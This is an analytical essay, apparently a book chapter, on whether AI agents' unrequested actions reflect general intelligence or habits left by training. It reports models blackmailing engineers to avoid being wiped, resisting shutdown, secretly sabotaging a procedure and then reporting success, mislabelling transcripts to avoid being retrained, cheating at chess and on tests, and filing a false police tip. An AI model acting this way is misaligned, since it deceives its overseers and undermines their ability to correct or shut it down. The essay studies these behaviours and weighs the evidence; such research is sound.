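Training can also leave a model with a habit that serves no purpose. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models were putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Nobody had asked for this, and the company could not explain it at first.

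Staff eventually found that the creatures clustered in conversations with users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These conversations produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explains some of the difference. To explain the rest, staff compared outputs with and without creatures from the same training tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures.

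OpenAI applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, yet during training mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion outside it. The company attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's writing, some of that writing became training material, and the model then became even more likely to mention them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

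This is unusually good evidence of where the habit came from, because staff identified the reward itself and measured what it favoured. Their explanation of how the habit spread is less well supported. The two rates rose together, and staff later found creature words in GPT-5.5's training data, but OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reward.

If a reward for playful writing can leave a model with a habit of mentioning goblins where they don't belong, a reward for finishing difficult tasks could also leave a misplaced habit. The model might keep pushing when something blocks its way. Unlike the goblins, that would look a lot like initiative.

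### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

The main evidence that models fall back on pretraining comes from Anthropic's attempt to explain one alarming result. In 2025 the company published experiments in which models from several developers, working as agents in invented situations, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes from one version, in which the model has the goal of serving American interests and the task of reading and answering emails. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It reasons that it could not serve its goal once decommissioned, notes that using the affair might count as blackmail, and decides to use the affair anyway.

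Although this looks like a textbook instrumental subgoal, the model had much less to work out than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The scenario's designers had put both the threat and the means of resisting it in the emails the model had to read.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses about why Claude 4, the family of models that Anthropic was then developing, had behaved like this:

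1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
2. Some other part of Claude's training, such as the part that builds its capabilities, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's training for good behaviour consisted of chats without tool use. This worked well enough for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the model to act on its own with access to an inbox. On their account, Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. The idea is plausible, because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as such texts usually do, and in fiction a machine that discovers a secret affair just before someone switches it off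 rarely carries on with its routine work.

The researchers' evidence against the first two hypotheses is that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training, even in a model that had received none of their new safety material. This is reasonable evidence against the first hypothesis but much weaker evidence against the second, because the experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, which the researchers expected to be the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. If training in coding or some other skill had caused the blackmail, this experiment would probably have missed it.

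In a related test, an agent can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate for Claude was still quite high. The name does not change what the agent could gain by sabotage, so the result suggests that what the model learned in post-training was tied to a character called Claude and transferred poorly to other characters. This is consistent with a gap in post-training, but it does not show what filled that gap.

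To test whether expectations from pretraining mattered, the researchers generated 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fictional stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution. They trained a model on the stories straight after pretraining, then on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model that had skipped the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. With a larger set of documents, which mixed positive stories with writing about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

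These results show that a model's behaviour as an agent can depend on what it has read about AI characters. Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that Claude most likely got its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this. They added good stories without removing bad ones, and good stories might also counteract behaviour that had a different cause. The fall to 19% cannot be credited to stories alone, because the documents also taught the model what Anthropic wanted. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to such documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter.

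The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. In each, the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. This reduced average misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced a second set of responses in which the assistant also behaved properly but was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on this set reduced the rate to about 3%.

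The drop is very weak evidence about where the behaviour came from, because training this close to a test can suppress behaviour with almost any cause. The gap between 15% and 3% is more informative. If Claude had only lacked examples of an AI behaving well in such a scene, 10,000 of them should have helped a great deal. Explanations helped much more, so the model's conduct probably depends on reasons it has learned to weigh as well as on scenes it has learned to continue. However, the second set may simply have been better written and taught more per example.

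### Changing what a model reads about AI

A better test of the pretraining explanation is to change the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the writing about AI that each one saw. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One was what developers would want. The other, which the researchers counted as misaligned, would help with a wide range of goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

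| Writing about AI in the training text | Misaligned choices, topics that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Anthropic's experiments had no equivalent of the second row. When the researchers removed most of the writing about AI from the training data, the models chose the misaligned action less often, so ordinary text about AI does seem to make models more likely to misbehave. The effect is modest, though. Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the model trained on the unaltered data had no real preference for misbehaving.

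The researchers could create such a preference by adding the bad documents in a short final stage of training. Misaligned choices then rose to 74%, and to 68% on topics the documents had not covered. These models were far too weak to work as agents, yet training on documents alone had given them a clear preference for self-preservation. This weakens the case for treating that preference as a marker of AGI. But the questions listed the options, so the study did not test whether a weak model could find such an option for itself.

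The effects partly survived post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unaltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra good documents. But the model trained on extra bad documents throughout pretraining chose it only 21% of the time, less often than the unaltered model, so these models were not simply copying their training documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

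The study also gives less support to the idea that science fiction is to blame. Stories about good AIs worked much less well than documents dealing directly with high-stakes dilemmas, although Anthropic got good results from stories. Tice and colleagues point out that much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from gentle stories to serious situations. Their filter also removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we cannot tell from the results which of the two caused the harm.

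### Agents left without a task

If training supplies what a model does when nothing else guides it, this should show most clearly in an agent with no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agent ended each cycle by writing itself a note, which became the starting point of the next cycle. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who only replied, but it had no other way to affect the world.

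Some of the agents set themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent on self-experiments | Runs spent on philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

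One o3 agent studied ant colonies, designed a new search algorithm based on them and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced through it by reasoning and found four bugs. One Opus agent considered whether it remained the same thing from one cycle to the next, and compared its identity to a jazz improvisation. A Gemini agent predicted its own next action, got it wrong and called the result fascinating.

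Szeider thinks training on human writing explains this behaviour better than self-awareness does, and describes it as sophisticated pattern matching. He did not test this explanation, and human writing alone cannot explain the differences between models in the table. All six models learned from a great deal of human writing, yet OpenAI's two models always started projects and Opus always turned to philosophy. Differences in how the companies trained their models probably matter too. Szeider suspects that OpenAI's models have a strong bias toward completing tasks.

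The set-up may also have encouraged the agent to philosophise, since the prompt described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles. Szeider also ran most of the models on settings that make their output less random, which may account for some of the consistency between runs.

None of the agents asked the operator for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. Omohundro's argument suggests that an agent would make such requests if it could not otherwise reach its goal. These agents had no goal until they invented one, and they could easily pursue the goals they invented with the capabilities they had.

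### Borrowed ideas and competent use

The main weakness of the confusion reading is that behaviour can come from training without being confused. Even if the o3 agent started a project only because training had made it likely to start projects, it had to understand the program to find the bugs. People borrow from stories too. A manager who has never dismissed anyone may remember how a character in a novel did it, and do it well or badly. She would be confused if she followed the novel where her own situation was different, but not merely because she got the idea from it.

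AlphaGo's move came from training too, since the program had improved by playing against itself. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and unwanted exploits. If so, knowing that an act came from training does not settle whether it was clever. It would help to know whether the system adjusted its behaviour to its situation.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. By then Anthropic had largely fixed the original problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the old tests. The researchers invented new situations, had another AI play the people in them, and soon found new unrequested acts.

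In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a research project at Google DeepMind. It objects that an experimental procedure would stop a model from withdrawing its consent, but the project leader overrules it. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported that all had gone well. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Most other models also interfered in some runs but nearly always told the team.

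In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believes its company is publishing a misleading safety result. It fails to reach anyone outside the company, so it gives a frightened employee the evidence and helps her word a question, which she posts in a chat channel shared with safety researchers at other organisations.

Lynch and colleagues conclude that in cases like these the models correctly identified a harm and then acted against the people in charge, when they could have openly refused. Misunderstanding played a larger part in a different group of failures, where models helped users do harm. GPT-5.5, for instance, helped a company founder conceal a suspicious payment and never mentioned that this might be fraud. But the founder had asked for this help, so the behaviour was not unrequested.

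Someone who favours the confusion reading has good answers to much of this. If blackmail came from a gap in safety training, closing that gap would leave others for people to find if they looked. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they were testing. Machines that protect other machines and employees who expose their companies are also common in fiction. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. The blackmail may not have disappeared completely, either. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

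The mislabelling experiment is harder to explain as confusion carried over from training. Lynch and colleagues asked models to read transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always that it had not. When told that the correct label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When told that the wrong label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 17% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were identical in both cases, so the models were responding to the stated consequences of their answers.

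That is what one would expect from a system pursuing an aim, not merely repeating a familiar pattern. The aim itself probably came from training, since models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels and the researchers had deliberately chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important. A gap in post-training is therefore a poor explanation here, because the models seem to have been defending values they learned in post-training. However, the experiment required little planning, because the prompt stated what each label would do and the models only had to choose between them.

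## The case that initiative and general intelligence are separate things

Some people accept that AI agents act with purpose but see little sign of general intelligence in it. They argue that a system can do something clever without being able to do much else, and that whether it acts unasked depends heavily on how its developers trained it. If they are right, the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July showed real initiative, but forecasters would need other evidence to judge how general the models are.

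### AlphaGo's best and worst moves

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Players first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for an operator's error. One of its neural networks, trained to predict human moves, put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search through possible continuations suggested that the move would help it win.

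Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own. AlphaGo's network had given move 78 a similarly tiny probability, and the program responded badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at the time that the mistake came at move 79, when AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that any strong amateur would have rejected, and eventually resigned. Programs of its kind often play like this when they are losing, because they pick moves that work only if the opponent overlooks an obvious reply.

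The ability behind AlphaGo's move 37 did not extend even to every position in Go, and the program could do nothing outside the game. But the move was not unrequested, because DeepMind had given AlphaGo the task of winning and it chose from the legal moves. The example is therefore good evidence against inferring general intelligence from surprise, but much weaker evidence against inferring it from initiative.

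### Shortcuts from digital evolution

Programs far simpler than AlphaGo have also found solutions that nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects examples from researchers. In digital evolution, a computer scores a population of candidate programs or designs on some task, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Nothing in the process understands the task or plans ahead.

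In one of the simplest examples, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that reached high speeds by falling over.

In one experiment, students evolved programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One successful program made moves absurdly far away. When an opposing program tried to expand its record of the board to include the distant square, it ran out of memory, crashed and lost. Almost thirty years later, TIME reported on an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had language models play chess against a much stronger program. Two of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, sometimes tampered with the game to make their opponent forfeit, although nobody had suggested it. The evolved program had also won by disrupting the game, but it had no understanding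 that it was playing one.

The third example resembles a worry about current language models, that they behave better when they recognise a test. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He put each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent had. The copying rate later rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to respond to the inputs in the test environment by not copying themselves, and copied quickly again once outside it. Observers tend to credit a language model with cunning when it behaves better in a test, but Ofria's organisms did something similar without any cunning.

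All three results came from a long series of failures, and no single organism or program worked anything out. The planning argument, however, is about a system that finds a useful step in a situation it has not met before. The o1-preview model came closer to that. In a losing position, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and it was not the product of earlier generations that had failed at the same game.

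Modern models, however, have a long history of trial and error in training. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, points out that a model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work. A shortcut that seems improvised may therefore be a variation on one that training rewarded many times. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how the model arrived at the shortcut, because blind search can produce the same result.

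### Acting without intelligence, and intelligence that does not act

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes furthest in separating initiative from intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that engineers have learned to build things that act successfully without the intelligence a person would need for the same task. A dishwasher gets plates clean without knowing what a plate is. Floridi thinks language models do something similar with text.

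His definition of agency is undemanding. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he required that an agent interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside trigger, and adapt the rules by which it changes. An email filter that learns from its user and tidies the inbox overnight would arguably qualify. On this view, an unrequested act is good evidence of agency but no evidence of intelligence.

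Floridi is right that a system can succeed at one task without everything a person would bring to it. The claim that language models have no intelligence at all is harder to accept. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If this required no intelligence, then "intelligence" must mean something other than the ability to solve hard problems, perhaps understanding or experience. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so the dispute about AGI would hardly change even if Floridi were right about understanding.

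Other writers hold that a system can have general intelligence without initiative. In a 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that existing language models already have general intelligence. One objection is that the models don't form goals of their own or start anything unprompted. Chen and his co-authors reply that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare the models to an oracle that answers only when consulted, which would still be highly intelligent if it could answer any question well.

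Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build an AI that has no goals to pursue in the world. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would combine a model of the world, which generates theories to explain the data, with a system that uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Bengio hopes it could help with research and check whether actions proposed by AI agents are dangerous.

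One common worry about the Scientist AI proposal is that someone would quickly turn the system into an agent. They could ask it which action was most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. This is a serious problem for safety, but it supports the idea that intelligence and initiative are separable, because a short program would add initiative without changing the system's knowledge. The proposal is still weak evidence about real systems, because nobody has built a Scientist AI as capable as the leading agents, and a system may have to act in the world to become that capable.

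The argument from separability also has a gap, because initiative could be a good marker of AGI even if an intelligent system need not have any. Fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for influenza, yet a doctor reasonably treats it as a sign because the two often occur together. The philosophical arguments show that initiative and general intelligence can each occur without the other, but not how often this happens, which a forecaster needs to know.

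In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a reason to expect that initiative and general intelligence will often diverge in AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, they don't think intelligence can be measured on a single scale. One reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible would give a very different result.

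In people, some abilities are a rough guide to others. Doing well on IQ-test puzzles, for example, may go with other kinds of competence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against assuming the same connections in AI, whose "strange intelligence" combines superhuman strengths with failures that few people would share. Observers could be wrong to think an AI agent generally capable after seeing it repair an unexpected fault, even if they would be right to think so of a new employee.

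The warning also applies to sceptics. Some image classifiers make absurd mistakes, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have concluded that these systems are not intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The July agents wasted days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, but by the same reasoning, this doesn't show that they were generally stupid.

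Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not measure how weak the connections are in AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would be of little use if performance on them were unrelated. But models rank differently in different subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. These differences are small, but developers train for these skills deliberately. Willingness to act unasked could be much less closely tied to other abilities.

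### Does cheating increase with capability?

If unrequested behaviour were a good marker of general intelligence, more capable models should show more of it. The best available figures are on cheating. In December 2026 Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports some of these rates. The table compares five of them with each model's general capability. Capability is measured on Epoch's index for the top two and on a similar index by the testing company Artificial Analysis for the others.

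| Model | Cheating rate | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Set the record on Epoch's index, with 174 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Third on Artificial Analysis' index |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Below Gemini 4 Carbon, which Neon narrowly beats |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Below Gemini 4 Carbon |

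The standings of the last three come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Among these models, the most capable cheat least. If a run is equally likely to come from GPT-6.2 Astra or Grok 4.7, and the model cheated, the odds that it was Grok are 50.9 to 0.8, or about 64 to 1. Someone who took cheating as a sign of the more capable model would therefore nearly always be wrong.

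Five models are too few to establish that cheating falls as capability rises, and the companies' models differ in training as well as capability. A model that cheats often is also not necessarily weak. According to Tom's Hardware, Grok 4.7 did better than Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work. Astra and Fable are nearly equal on Epoch's index, yet Fable cheats five times as often. With 25 scenarios, though, a few difficult ones might explain that gap.

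The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in cheating, in either direction, in its own cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Another AI model reviewed the full record of each run for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. It may have missed some, so AISI treats its figures as minimum rates. AISI concludes that training, not just raw capability, substantially affects how much a model cheats.

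AISI staff set up one test wrongly, so the model taking it, like several of the July agents, had no legitimate way to succeed. It tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The faulty test may explain as much of the model's behaviour as its intelligence does, though a press report of this incident alone would make the model seem exceptionally enterprising.

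An experiment on smaller models gives more direct evidence that training matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* studied how models learn to cheat, using about 750 coding problems and 26 ways of cheating on them. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly unless they were explicitly asked to look for ways to do it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, once trained to cheat on some problems, started cheating on others much more readily. Something about how each model family was made therefore affects whether cheating becomes a general tendency.

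The strongest evidence linking initiative to capability comes from an older study, Palisade's chess experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after researchers prompted them, while the newer o1-preview and R1 tried to without prompting. The newer models were better at reasoning, but their developers had also trained them with far more reinforcement learning. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, told TIME that rewarding models for solving difficult problems trains them "to be relentless". Such training would explain the result at least as well as greater intelligence would.

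These findings are consistent with each other if capability limits which unrequested acts a model can manage, and training largely determines how many of those it carries out. A model cannot use a route it cannot find, so the first time any model manages a particular act, observers learn something about that model's minimum ability, but they learn much less from later repetitions.

Unrequested behaviour can require very little ability. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip went to spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The act was serious because it involved the police and a murder inquiry, but submitting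 a tip online is a simple task. Anthropic's much stronger models were already available by then, so Haiku would be an unlikely place to look for the first signs of AGI.

### Initiative in open-ended work

The willingness to abandon a failing approach or try an idea that nobody has suggested is a different kind of initiative, and it matters more for general intelligence. Even the best models do poorly at this. Epoch gave six of them tasks drawn from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had used the words "not yet" to sum up an earlier round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

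Epoch's staff marked the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though the two score nearly the same on the benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which may partly explain why they rarely started again. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

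A Princeton-based team found similar weaknesses over a longer period. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the team obtained the main research questions of two unpublished papers from their authors and gave each paper's questions to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, even though the team had encouraged them to use it.

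The agents also ignored explicit rules on the length of the paper, how long to spend exploring and how often to have their work reviewed, while showing hardly any of the initiative that the project needed. Two papers make a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the Princeton team's agents gave up on their best ideas within a day, whereas the OpenAI agents in the July incident spent days organising projects to deceive a scorer. The OpenAI agents had a score to pursue, while an open research question has no simple check of success. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if training rewards models mainly for passing checks.

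### What a low cheating rate can hide

The models with low cheating rates may still be able to overstep. Developers try to train the behaviour out, as OpenAI did with Astra after the July incident and Anthropic did with blackmail in newer Claude models. People who see initiative as a sign of general intelligence can therefore argue that Gray Swan measured restraint, and that the underlying ability has kept growing.

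They are probably right, but this makes the cheating rate an even less useful marker, as the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol already suggested. Defenders can still point to the most impressive act by any model, which still counts even if later models are more restrained. That act is strong evidence for the particular abilities it required. Whether it is evidence for others depends on how closely abilities go together in AI, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel question the assumption that they do.

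A low rate in one set of tests may also not carry over to other settings. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat in programming environments, then trained it in them. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive and sabotage. Further training made it look well behaved in conversation, but it continued to misbehave in programming.

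Cheating is only one kind of unrequested behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it often goes beyond the job and seems to aim for what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz relies on his own impressions and those of other users, so the two findings are hard to compare, but a model could easily cheat very little and still do a lot that nobody asked for.

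The planning argument is mainly about useful extra steps, which tests of cheating don't cover. These steps may well become more common as models improve, since a model has to understand a task well to see what the instructions left out. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the author asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights and knob, and wrote six games for it. He hadn't specified any of these steps, but they all served his request. He calls the model "almost" AGI because it could also do things as different as making a film and planning a business, all of which he had asked it to do.

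## Models that resisted shutdown: purposeful planning or unclear instructions?

Shutdown resistance has produced the best-documented dispute between the initiative and confusion readings. Researchers have tested it under different instructions, which they can't do for most disputed incidents because those happened once, in conditions that nobody can fully recreate. In 2025 Palisade Research, which also ran the chess experiment, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. A team at Google DeepMind then rebuilt the experiment, reworded the instructions and found that the behaviour disappeared. The two groups have since tried each other's wording and argued about what the results mean.

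### Palisade's experiment

Palisade asked each model to solve a set of easy maths problems on a computer, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could request the problem anyway and lose the chance to finish, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. The models differed greatly, and all the results depended on how strongly and clearly Palisade worded the instruction to allow shutdown. Some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

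In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models in Palisade's study, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

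Thorstad finds the high starting rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Without any instruction about shutdown, interfering was arguably an extra step toward finishing the maths. It became disobedience only when Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, so Grok 4's 72% interference rate after that instruction is more striking than its starting rate.

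Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when Palisade put it in the system prompt. Developers normally put standing instructions there, and the model reads them before the user's message and usually gives them more authority. Neither reading explains this result well. If the models were unsure which instruction took priority, the more authoritative position should have made them more likely to obey. If they were planning carefully, there is no obvious reason the position would have changed their behaviour.

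### DeepMind's re-examination

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated why models behaved like this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro received the shutdown notice along with its third problem. They ran 1,000 episodes with each of three versions of the instructions.

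| What the instructions said about shutdown | Episodes in which Gemini went straight on to the step that triggered it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might appear, and Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |

In the first row, Gemini failed to comply 93% of the time, but the team defined compliance very strictly. Gemini complied only if its very next action was to request another problem. Submitting its answers early, saving its results or looking through some files first all counted as non-compliance, so the 93% is not a rate of interference with the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful interference, so it would have ignored an episode in which the model looked around and then let the shutdown happen. The two groups' percentages are therefore not comparable.

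The last row also reflects two changes to the instructions. The team told Gemini which instruction took priority, and also told it to keep requesting problems after the shutdown notice. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and those episodes had counted as failures. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the clearer priority.

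The team also read what Gemini wrote before it acted. When it had a warning but did not comply, it always wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. Gemini also suspected a trick, wondering whether the shutdown was part of the real challenge, in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one. Because the warning made non-compliance much rarer, this suspicion became less common overall, falling from about 31% of all episodes to about 14%.

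One reader of the post objected that the instructions were not very ambiguous. If a teacher sets a maths quiz and tells students to let anyone who comes for their pen take it, a student would be unlikely to hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who is about to pick up a key, and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early, will probably assume the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini was facing very easy problems and a sudden, dramatic notice, so its suspicion was reasonable. It was also partly right, since this was a test and nobody needed the answers.

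Two further experiments tested for self-preservation. In the first, the team kept the clear statement of priorities but told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 episodes. In 500 samples, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under either version of the clarified instructions. In the second experiment, the team used the original, unclarified instructions but removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

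Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team accepts that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment. Even so, these results are good evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, because a model with such a drive should also have resisted after finishing the maths. They are not evidence against planning, because a model that resists only to finish the task would also allow the shutdown once it had the answers and no longer needed to stay on.

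### Does a clearer instruction count against planning?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar point in the comments under the Google DeepMind post. He was interested in whether models follow the reasoning that makes avoiding shutdown useful for almost any goal. He thought a model could follow that reasoning and still obey an explicit order, because it currently gives more weight to following instructions. In his view, this explained the data better than ambiguous instructions did. He also doubted that rewording the instructions would help for long, since an instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from, for example, reporting its user to the government.

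Nanda disagreed and distinguished two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, the model reasons that a shutdown would stop it from finishing the task it has been set, so it should prevent the shutdown. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. He thought that narrow reasoning and attempts to follow instructions fully explained the results. General self-preservation might exist too, but he no longer regarded the experiment as evidence for it.

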